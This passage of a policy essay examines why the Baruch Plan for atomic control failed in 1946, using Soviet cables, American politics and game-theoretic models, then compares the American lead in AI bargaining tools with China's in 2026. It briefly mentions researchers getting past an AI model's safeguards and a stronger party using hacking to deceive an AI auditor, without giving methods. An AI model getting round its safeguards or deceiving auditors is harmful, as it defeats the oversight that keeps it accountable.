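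On 5 December Baruch submitted a resolution and pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Gromyko cabled a translation to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). All UN members could join the proposed treaty with equal rights and duties. It would prohibit atomic weapons, provide for the disposal of existing bombs and give inspectors free access. The permanent members would agree not to use their veto to protect a violator. The system would take effect only after every country whose participation was essential had ratified it, so a majority could recommend the treaty but not impose it on the Soviet Union.

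The vote took place on 30 December at Lake Success, New York. Peter Kihss, who was there for the *New York Herald Tribune*, gives the time as 3:27 p.m. in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Later accounts disagree about where and when the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy dates it 31 December. The number of votes shows that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve members in 1946, the Council's eleven plus Canada. The confusion over the date probably arose because the commission had to send its report to the Council by 31 December.

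The commission voted on whether to adopt a report that closely followed Baruch's resolution, so no government took on any obligation. The Department of Energy says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The report did include a prohibition, but as part of a treaty on control. Gromyko wanted a separate convention on prohibition and asked again that day for one to be prepared without delay. He also objected to the veto clause, which he said would undermine the Security Council and contradict the UN Charter, though by then he accepted that inspectors could make some day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

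Kihss called the veto over punishment the only major disagreement. This was too hopeful, because Gromyko later attacked the whole idea of international ownership as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Security Council took up the report early in 1947. On 10 March it declared that any agreement its members had expressed on parts of the report was only preliminary, and asked the commission to write another report.

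## Did the Soviet Union find American offers credible?

The Soviet Union may have refused the Baruch Plan because it did not believe that the United States would ever give up its bombs. It may have believed the offer but disliked the terms, above all foreign control of its mines and the loss of its veto. Or Stalin may have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. The reason matters because a temporary leader can respond to disbelief by making a gesture that requires a greater sacrifice, or to objections by improving the terms, but it can do little about a rival that has already decided to catch up.

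### What Stalin and his ministers wrote

The strongest evidence that Stalin wanted his own bomb is the timing of the Soviet programme. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. That November his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said in a speech that no country could keep a technical secret for long. Molotov promised that the Soviet Union would have "atomic energy and many other things, too" (Resis 1988, *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*). The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan.

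Still, running a bomb programme does not prove that Stalin would never have traded it away. The United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated, and a government that expected the talks to fail had good reason to prepare for that. What Soviet leaders told each other about a deal would be better evidence.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, presents cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged in the autumn of 1946, during the UN meetings in New York. On 27 October Molotov outlined a disarmament proposal that treated a ban on atomic weapons as the most urgent task. Two days later he put it to the General Assembly, denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

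The Americans replied that Molotov's proposal lacked any international control. On 7 November he suggested adding permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. He asked only that conventional arms and atomic energy be inspected separately, because he expected atomic inspection to be permanent and arms inspection to be temporary.

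Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had already pressed for something similar. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

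Soviet conduct in the talks looks more like an effort to win an argument than to reach a deal. Skobeltsyn worried about how the Soviet position appeared, and Molotov proposed inspection after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for lacking it. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the talks without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and offering a coherent alternative did that better than simply refusing.

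Skobeltsyn also objected that any international control body would probably be American in reality, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. A Soviet official with this view could believe everything in Baruch's speech and still reject the plan, since it would put Soviet mines under such a body. Truman called the vote of ten to none a tribute to the plan's fairness in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation, but Skobeltsyn could have taken it as confirmation of his fear, since only Poland had sided with the Soviet Union.

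The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press concerned its stages. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. This was a reasonable complaint about the terms, but a government that wanted no deal could also have made it. The complaint persisted at least until November 1948, when, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a directive told Soviet delegates that quotas on atomic production would be useless without a ban on the weapons.

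Forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his. The first remark supports the view that Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of the American offer, and the second suggests that he did not believe it. If Gromyko remembered correctly, disbelief may have been one of Stalin's reasons for building a bomb. Stalin never received a better offer, so the documents cannot show whether he would have refused one.

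### What the Americans did while they negotiated

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary and a former vice-president, thought American conduct was undermining the offer. In a letter to Truman on 23 July, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked how other countries would see $13 billion for the armed forces, continued bomb production, new long-range bombers and a search for air bases over half the globe. He feared they would conclude that the United States either thought war inevitable or wanted to intimidate everyone else. He asked Truman to imagine that Russia had the bomb, and bases within a thousand miles of the American coast, while the United States had neither.

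Wallace's list included the tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. American forces exploded an atomic bomb above a fleet of target ships there on 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, and another under water on 25 July. The government had planned the tests before it chose Baruch and had invited Soviet observers, so it probably did not intend them as a threat. But it had already postponed the tests once and could have done so again while the UN commission was starting work.

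Wallace most sharply criticized the order of disclosure. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stock of bombs, working plants, bombers and bases, yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately and would decide afterwards whether to continue negotiating.

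This overlooks a third Soviet card, a large army close to western Europe. Wallace knew about it, because he warned in the same letter that the Red Army would promptly occupy the continent if the United States attacked. But his criticism was a fair description of the atomic talks. He wanted a treaty that fixed the sequence of events, which would have made it harder for Washington to stop once it had learned what it wanted to know.

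Wallace's department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed about to leak. According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a press report from that day, he favoured seeking an accord even though the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had equal atomic strength. He had also criticised the administration's policy towards Russia in a speech that month, and Truman asked him to resign. Soviet diplomats could read in the newspapers that an American cabinet member considered the offer lopsided and had lost his job.

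In July Truman wrote privately to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch had said much the same in public, more politely, so Soviet officials did not need to see the letter to know the American position. The letter shows that those who doubted that the Americans would disarm early had understood Truman correctly.

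On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which restricted atomic secrets even further. It gave the federal government control of bomb material and created a civilian commission to manage it. It also barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Truman recalled in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, that Prime Minister Clement Attlee had feared this.

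The law did require the new commission to work in line with any international arrangements, and in February Truman (1946) had asked Congress to let the commission carry out agreements on inspection at once. But Congress would not share secrets even with Britain, so a Soviet official had little reason to expect it to share them with Moscow. The open political system that Ikenberry says reassured allies also let a rival see clearly how reluctant the Americans were.

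### Did the plan cost an insincere leader anything?

Baruch's staff did consider halting bomb production as a gesture. On 4 October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Baruch, finished a secret memo on whether the United States should do so immediately. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)*, Tolman doubted that a halt would help because the Soviets would say that production was continuing in secret, or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs. He also thought that relations would suffer badly if the United States announced a halt and later resumed production.

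According to Wellerstein, the United States had bomb material and other parts but no fully assembled weapons through 1947. Knowing this might have reassured the Soviet government a little, but American officials thought that revealing it would give the other side an advantage, so they got no credit for having built so few bombs. Wellerstein also points out that halting only weapons production, while the plants kept making bomb material, would have changed the military position very little. Even an insincere government could therefore have easily agreed to it.

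The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, developed a theory of when such gestures work. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model as a two-round game. Each state is either benign, preferring to cooperate with its partner, or hostile, preferring to exploit it. Each knows its own type but has to guess the other's.

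A state's cooperation in the first round can show that it is benign, depending on the stakes. If they are very small, a hostile state cooperates too, so that it can exploit the other state later when more is at stake. If they are very large, even a benign state is too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. Between these extremes, only a benign state cooperates.

Yoder and Haynes give these payoffs for a single round:

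| Outcome of a round | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

Let *a* be the size of the first round relative to the second, and suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. A hostile state that refuses to cooperate in the first round reveals that it is hostile, so its expected gain is only 0.2 × 2*a* = 0.4*a*. If it pretends to be benign, its expected gain is 0.2 × (*a* + 2) − 0.8*a* = 0.4 − 0.6*a*, which is lower than the gain from refusing once *a* is above 0.4. A benign state's expected gain is 0.4 − 0.4*a* from cooperating and 0.2*a* from refusing, so it cooperates as long as *a* is below about 0.67.

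The first round can therefore separate the two types if it is between 40% and 67% as important as the second. If the chance that the other side is benign falls to 10%, the range shrinks to 20–25%. Kydd argued that a suitable first step exists however little two states trust each other. The arithmetic supports this claim, but two very suspicious governments would have to choose that step precisely.

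The first American steps under the Baruch Plan fell well below this range. Disclosing science and ore data would have left American bombs and plants intact, which was too little to prove American sincerity. Much of the information was also worth little to Moscow, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed secrets to the Soviets from inside the American project, and the Soviet secret police had printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the official American account of the bomb. The first major Soviet step, opening the country to foreign surveyors, would have been much more dangerous, and was too much to ask of a government that doubted American sincerity.

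Zaidi and Dafoe note two drawbacks to making the offer: the talks raised public hopes, so a failure could embarrass the administration, and talking about giving up the bomb made it less useful as a threat. American negotiators could limit the embarrassment by making sure the Soviet Union took the blame, and they tried to. A leader with no intention of disarming could have made the same offer without losing much.

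The United States might have made a more convincing first move by shutting down its production of bomb material and letting foreign inspectors confirm this before anyone surveyed Soviet mines. This would have stopped an insincere leader from expanding its arsenal but left a sincere one with its existing bombs for protection. No document shows that Stalin would have responded. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory and found that medium-sized stakes worked best, as the model predicts. But players cooperated much less often than predicted, and those who began with little trust had particular trouble building it.

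Large gestures did eventually work between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1980s Gorbachev made deep military cuts, some without waiting for anything in return, and even many suspicious Americans stopped fearing a Soviet attack. He took risks that an expansionist leader would probably have avoided.

### When inspection helps an attacker

A government may have good reason to keep inspectors out even if it does not intend to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) begins with the puzzle of why states so rarely reach arms control agreements, even though arms races are wasteful and a state could in principle prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked.

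In their model, one state may build weapons in secret and another tries to watch it. A deal has to satisfy both. The watching state needs a high enough chance of detecting cheating that the other state would risk losing more by cheating than it could gain. The watched state needs to know that inspections will not reveal so much about its defences that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal.

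These needs can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States would sign only if inspectors had at least a 70% chance of finding a secret bomb project, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would also show American bombers where to strike. No amount of inspection would then suit both sides, even if both sincerely wanted a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain refused the inspections such limits would have required. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because the office that had hidden the weapons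 also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials mostly concluded that he still had weapons to hide.

Their evidence on the Cold War starts with a CIA report from 1951. Zaidi and Dafoe applied the argument to 1946, where it fits well. American planners knew so little about Soviet atomic sites that they struggled to choose targets, and a survey of Soviet mines would have helped them. Wallace's letter mentioned a school of military thinking that wanted to attack Russia before it had the bomb. Such an attack was not official policy and the American stockpile was still small, but a Soviet general would have been unwise to assume that either would remain true.

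Stalin also had political reasons. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and openness might have threatened his hold on power. Foreigners who visited Soviet uranium mines could have met prisoners working there.

The Soviet proposals from November 1946 onwards may therefore have been more than propaganda. Occasional inspections of known plants would have revealed fairly little, so Stalin could offer them at little risk. The Americans wanted much wider inspection because they worried about secret plants. A government that wanted a deal but feared attack might have offered much the same as one that wanted only to look reasonable, so we cannot infer the Soviet motive from the resistance to wider inspection.

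Technology that did not exist in 1946 can ease the problem. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to eliminate their medium-range land-based missiles after American negotiators found a way to check a Soviet factory with a sensor. It could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The confidential AI auditors that Forethought imagines would do something similar with documents and software.

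### Offers that did not involve the bomb

The Soviet Union also turned down American offers unrelated to atomic energy, which makes its behaviour harder to explain by the bomb alone. At Bretton Woods in 1944, Soviet delegates secured a quota of $1.2 billion in the International Monetary Fund, the third largest after those of the United States and Britain. Membership would have committed the Soviet Union to little, since it could have left at any time. Yet the Soviet government let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass without ratifying the agreement.

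Dislike of the terms explains the Soviet decision not to join the International Monetary Fund better than fear of American deception does. The Fund required members to report how much gold they held and mined, which the Soviet government kept secret. Its rules on currencies were of limited use to a country whose government controlled all foreign trade. Moscow also had not received the money it wanted most, an American loan. In September 1945, Resis writes, Stalin told visiting congressmen that a $6 billion loan would open a huge Soviet market to American goods, and offered to repay it in gold and raw materials. Britain got its American loan that December and the Soviet Union did not, a contrast that Wallace listed among the causes of Soviet distrust.

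Stalin had started his bomb programme the month before he met the congressmen, so deciding to build a bomb did not rule out an interest in American money. Resis finds that Soviet ideologists still considered the two countries natural trading partners at the end of 1945. A generous loan might have brought the Soviet Union into the Fund, but it was much less likely to persuade Stalin to stop work on the bomb.

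The Soviet Union refused Marshall aid after relations had grown much worse. In late June 1947 Molotov took a large team of advisers to Paris to discuss the American proposal with the British and French foreign ministers, so Moscow had probably not yet decided to refuse. He wanted each country to submit its own list of needs, but Britain and France insisted on a joint programme, which would require governments to disclose their resources and coordinate their plans. Molotov left on 2 July.

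Czechoslovakia had accepted an invitation to the larger conference that followed, but Stalin forced it to withdraw. Steil, in a history of the Marshall Plan, portrays Stalin as determined to crush the whole plan. The Czechs and Poles badly needed the money but did not receive it.

The Soviet Union had good reason to doubt that the United States meant to include it in the Marshall Plan. American officials expected a refusal, and many hoped for one, because Congress was very unlikely to vote money to rebuild the Soviet Union. The terms would also have tied eastern Europe's economies to the West, which Stalin would probably have rejected however sincere the offer.

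All three American offers asked the Soviet government to reveal things it kept secret. The Baruch Plan would have exposed its uranium, the International Monetary Fund its gold, and the Marshall Plan its economic resources and those of its neighbours. Western European governments already published much of this information and had less to fear from the United States learning the rest. The same terms could therefore be fairly easy for an ally to accept but dangerous for a rival.

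### Could control have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of atomic control overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Any plan with stages would favour one side at some point, and inspection strict enough to satisfy the Americans would have alarmed the Soviets. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and the two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have overcome these obstacles.

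Support in Washington was weak too, partly because many officials expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium ore to catch up soon. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably continue until 1956. Ikenberry's argument for restraint applies to a leader that expects to lose its advantage, and officials who did not expect to lose theirs saw little reason to make concessions for a deal.

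According to Zaidi and Dafoe, an agreement might have been possible only under very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with second place, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who cared far more about the distant future. They also list American coercion, including a successful attack on the Soviet programme, though this would have produced a very different kind of control.

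They also consider equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that treated both sides alike. This suggests that the American lead was an obstacle. Ikenberry thinks a wide gap in power makes weaker states more eager for lasting limits on the leader. But the gap with the Soviet Union made each stage of the plan lopsided and gave the Soviets a strong reason to catch up before signing anything.

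Zaidi and Dafoe mention that one historian speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty over a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, the Americans made their offer at a bad time, because Stalin was firmly in power and stayed there until 1953.

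Larson (2000) argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* that American and Soviet goals were often compatible during the Cold War, and that mistrust kept the two countries from agreements they could have reached. Her argument covers the whole period, so it is only indirect evidence about 1946. It is more persuasive for years when neither side had to give up or renounce its most important weapon.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn more from how the participants reasoned than from the outcome. They also had many more American sources than Soviet ones. Their judgement is therefore more reliable for the Baruch Plan than for every agreement the two governments might have tried.

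A ban on atomic tests would have needed far less inspection, because large explosions are hard to hide. But in 1946 it would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a type of weapon that the United States had already used in war. The two governments agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, after each had carried out more than a hundred tests.

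## How closely does a lead in AI tools resemble the American position after 1945?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 history of atomic control with AI in mind, and listed the ways the comparison between the two fails. They meant powerful AI in general, so applying their list to AI bargaining tools is an inference. The United States after 1945 also had both a lead in money and troops, which attracted allies, and a lead in atomic weapons, which alarmed the Soviet Union.

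| Feature | Money and troops, 1945–49 | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | AI bargaining tools, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Government, if Congress agreed | Government | Mostly companies |
| Length of lead | Decades | Four years | A few months for any one tool |
| Visibility | Obvious | Existence public, numbers secret | General models measured, bargaining skill not |
| Sharing | Easy, in instalments | Dangerous | Easy, as a service or a copy |
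| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible once others know how | Possible for a service, not for a copy |
| Value levels off | Slowly | Yes, once both sides can retaliate | Perhaps |
| Other side | Mainly allies | Mainly a rival | Both |

### What has changed since 2021

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so its delegate could offer to give them up. Today, however, companies own the best AI. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A president who promised a rival a copy of the best negotiating model would first have to get it from a company. Restricting access to a model is easier than handing it over. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had temporarily put export controls on two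 Anthropic models and told OpenAI to limit a new release to selected partners.

Private ownership may matter less for bargaining tools than for AI in general. A foreign ministry's tool would combine a company's model with the ministry's own records of past talks, and the ministry would decide when to use it. The president could not provide the money that reassured allies after 1945 on his own authority either, because Congress had to approve it. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly commands China's technology companies. Beijing could therefore probably carry out a promise about its companies more easily than Washington could, but foreigners would not find the promise any easier to check.

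Zaidi and Dafoe contrasted the heavy secrecy around the bomb with AI research, which was international and largely public. By late 2026 that description of AI research fits Chinese AI better than American AI. The leading American companies keep their models' weights private, while several Chinese developers publish theirs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was able to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by running it on American cloud computers (CAISI, 2026), whereas American planners in 1946 did not know where the Soviet uranium mines were.

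Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and fear of another attack gave international control much of its public support. Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI's dangers were harder to see. Some have since become plainer, and the export controls on two Anthropic models came after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of one and exposed the hacking abilities of the other. A bargaining tool, however, does its damage through a bad treaty, whose flaws may take years to come to light, and few voters will protest against a badly drafted tariff schedule. There will be less public pressure for restraint, but a government might be willing to share a negotiating program even if it would never share a weapon.

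Once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional bombs add less strategic value. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious plateau of this kind for AI, but bargaining tools may have one. A negotiation offers limited joint gains, and once a tool has found them all, a better tool can only change who gets what. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, only the weakest tier of models often signed loss-making contracts. On a task like that, a rival can avoid the worst deals with a middling AI, well before it catches up with the leader. But supply contracts are short, and searching a long treaty for loopholes may be more like hacking, where small differences in general ability can go with large differences in results.

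### How far ahead is the United States?

The newest measurement dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at when a closed model first matched the score of the best model whose weights anyone can download. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Because the closed model was American and the open one Chinese, the figure also gives some indication of the gap between the two countries. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the model's release to October, before Moonshot published the weights, so at release it trailed Fable 5.1 by only one to two months.

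Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, although DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Much of the difference comes from CAISI's use of some non-public tests, on which the model did worse. In July the commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, and at least four, and added that more now happens each month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

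Most of this evidence fits a lag of three to eight months. The lag may be longer because, as Raschka notes, American companies may have reached the same scores with private models before releasing anything.

The two governments may disagree about the size of the lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, the Chinese model scored 337, about 8% below the American leader's 368. The gap between the same two models can be described as a small percentage or as a lag of several months, so each government can cite an accurate figure that favors its position when they discuss the value of American restraint.

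### Who is ahead in bargaining?

All these figures concern general ability. CAISI tests hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index combines ten tests, and none of their names refers to negotiation or to checking compliance with agreements.

A general score is a poor guide to any single skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. That same month, the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing centres UK AISI and CAISI, found it significantly below the latest models at hacking. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported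 that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. American models could trail in bargaining, as they did in front-end coding, or be well ahead, as they were in hacking.

Liang and Xu come closest to comparing countries, because they set Alibaba's models against American ones. Alibaba's flagship did badly as a seller, but this result covers only one company and one type of contract. A government also draws on its own diplomats and archives when it negotiates, and no test of models can measure those.

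A lead in verification is even harder to define, because a confidential auditor is useful only if both sides trust its hardware and its operator. The difference in the two sides' hacking ability may be the most relevant measure, because the stronger side is better placed to deceive the auditor or read the information it is supposed to keep secret, and its rival will know this.

In 1946 the United States could ask for concessions in return for restraint because everyone knew it had the bomb. A leader that offers to restrain an advantage nobody can measure will have trouble getting anything in return. But uncertainty could also help, because if neither government knows which has the better negotiating AI, both may prefer neutral rules to the risk of being the weaker side. This applies finm's argument for early deals to a narrower technology.

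### Leads of months, treaties of years

A seven-month lead can last for years if the leader keeps advancing. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the United States has kept replacing each advantage before or soon after China matched it. The atomic monopoly lasted just over four years and ended in a single day. An AI lead could last longer than that, even though no single tool stays exclusive for long.

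This makes today's tools of little use in a trade. The North Atlantic Treaty took twenty months from Bevin's proposal to its entry into force, nearly three times the average Chinese lag. Bretton Woods took three to four years, five to seven times the lag. If a leader opened talks by offering to share its best model, the rival would probably have an equivalent before anyone ratified the agreement. The leader would have to offer something that keeps its value, such as access to the best model each year.

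AI might shorten negotiations, but approving an agreement can take longer than negotiating it. Britain and the United States negotiated their 1945 loan in about three months. It took another seven months to come into effect, mostly because Congress had to approve it, and better software would have done little to shorten that wait.

The nuclear record suggests that agreement does not depend on one country holding a lead. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) lists the main steps in controlling nuclear technology, all of which came after the American monopoly had ended: the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, the partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then the United States was making rules together with the Soviet Union, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons.

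Ikenberry's argument applies only if the leader expects to decline, and a leader that keeps renewing its lead can easily ignore that prospect. Vermeer writes that some American policymakers expected to keep the nuclear monopoly indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. In 2026, according to Axios, American leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then Kimi K3 appeared about half a year before analysts had expected a Chinese model that strong. After repeated surprises, Washington may accept that its lead is temporary, or it may try to develop AI faster.

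### Terms drafted with the leader's tools

The atomic bomb gave the United States a reason to offer the Baruch Plan but no help in drafting it, whereas an AI bargaining tool can help its owner draft the terms it offers. A rival with weaker tools may therefore suspect that a treaty that seems fair contains disadvantages it has missed.

An invented example shows how this can stop a good deal. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 to the rival if it is what it seems, and −20 if the leader has planted a harmful loophole in it. Before checking, the rival thinks the two equally likely. Its own AI finds a planted loophole with probability *c* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the treaty still contains a loophole is (1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*). Signing is worthwhile only if that chance is below one third, which requires *c* to be above one half.

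| Chance of finding a planted loophole (*c*) | Chance that a clean-looking text has one | Value of signing to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 5 |
| 50% | 33% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −2.4 |

At 30% the rival refuses even an honest leader's offer, because it cannot tell an honest leader from a dishonest one. The further ahead the leader's tool is, the better it can hide things, which lowers *c* and makes the leader's offers less valuable. Concessions may not help much, because if the leader readily accepts the rival's amendment, the rival may suspect that the leader's AI has found it worthless.

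In one minor case in 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants expected other governments to take their rule about thorium on trust. But the worst features of the American plan were easy to see. Wallace and *Pravda* both pointed out that the order of the stages favoured the United States. If the terms that matter most are usually this obvious, better drafting tools will give the leader an advantage mainly in the minor details.

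A rival can also protect itself by insisting on a short treaty or having several models from different countries check the text. A great power that discovers a trap can refuse to carry out the clause, because no court can force it to. Hidden clauses are most dangerous where somebody enforces the text, as in commercial arbitration or trade disputes between allies. They may therefore do more damage between allies than between rivals, even though suspicion will be strongest between rivals.

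### Restraint that nobody can see

Suppose the leader promises to negotiate without its best model, and its delegates arrive with no computers. An official in the capital may still have run ten thousand simulations of the talks the night before and given the delegates a page of advice to memorise. Neither the other side nor most of the leader's own citizens have any way to find out.

Baruch's adviser Richard Tolman had a similar worry about a halt to bomb production. But making bombs requires large plants, which inspectors could have watched. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear technology is easier to verify than AI, and Vermeer finds that controls on a technology work mainly through its physical parts. A bargaining tool does run on physical chips, but the same chips run other software too, and one set of negotiations would need very few of them.

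A rival can more easily verify that the leader has shared a tool than that it is holding back from using one. If the leader hands over a copy of its loophole finder, the rival can test it on old treaties. The rival still can't know whether the leader has kept a better one, but it now has a higher chance of finding a planted loophole, which it lacked in the example.

### A tool for rent

An AI company can sell the use of a negotiating model by the hour while keeping the weights, and it can stop selling at any time. The United States could not rent out its bomb this way, but it could protect allies with it, which gave them some of the benefit without possession and helped persuade West Germany not to build its own.

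An ally may be uncomfortable relying on American AI tools in negotiations. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or regulation, and the temporary export controls of 2026 showed that Washington can restrict access too. Allies could come to fear abandonment, as European governments did in the 1940s. They would also be sending their negotiating secrets to an American company, perhaps before talks with the United States.

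An ally that lost its American AI service could download an open-weight model instead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have been only four months behind closed models on average, so the ally would fall back by about four months. Western Europe, by contrast, had no other supplier of dollars in 1947. Having an alternative makes the ally safer and gives the leader much less to bargain with.

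A rival is unlikely to trust the service with its secrets, but it might buy access to learn from it, and it would keep what it learned even if the leader later switched the service off. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also see other causes of China's progress, including greater efficiency. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, copying, espionage and ordinary use of American models.

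Atoms for Peace, which spread nuclear materials and knowledge for civilian use from 1953, is a precedent for selling access under conditions. Vermeer judges that it probably sped up proliferation, but also cites the view that it produced many of the most important elements of today's nuclear controls.

### Which precedent fits allies, and which fits China?

The institutions built after 1945 are the better guide to relations with allies. The American lead over them in AI is wide, as Ikenberry's theory requires. By Segal's figures, the United States produced forty notable AI models in 2024 and Europe produced three, and in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI. Allies also have more use for help with drafting and monitoring agreements, because they sign many detailed ones with each other and mostly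 keep them. But they do not need American AI as badly as they needed dollars and protection in 1947. They also have recent reasons to doubt American promises, and Segal thinks heavy-handed American policy towards AI companies could make them distrust American technology as well.

The Baruch Plan is a better comparison for China, a rival that worries about inspection and about terms written by the leader. Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers were in less of a zero-sum contest than the United States and the Soviet Union, and knew more about each other. The claim about knowledge has held up well, since the United States and China can each study many of the other's models. But the claim that the contest is less zero-sum looks weaker after years of export controls and accusations of theft.

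The American lead over China in AI is also much smaller than the American lead over the Soviet Union was in 1946. By Ikenberry's reasoning, this makes a grand bargain less likely, because a leader only a few months ahead has little to offer. But it makes a modest bargain easier to keep by Powell's reasoning, because a deal collapses when power shifts by more than the deal saves the two sides, and closing a small gap shifts power only a little. The two governments might therefore be able to agree on shared drafting or auditing tools, though a similar agreement on the bomb would have been impossible.

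The resemblance depends on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival staying small. Segal describes a future in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and middle powers such as the European Union, India and Japan never catch up with the United States and China. If self-improving AI also opened a lasting gap between the United States and China, a lead in bargaining tools would be a minor part of a much larger lead, and the leader would have a chance to make its advantage permanent, which the Americans of 1946 never quite had.

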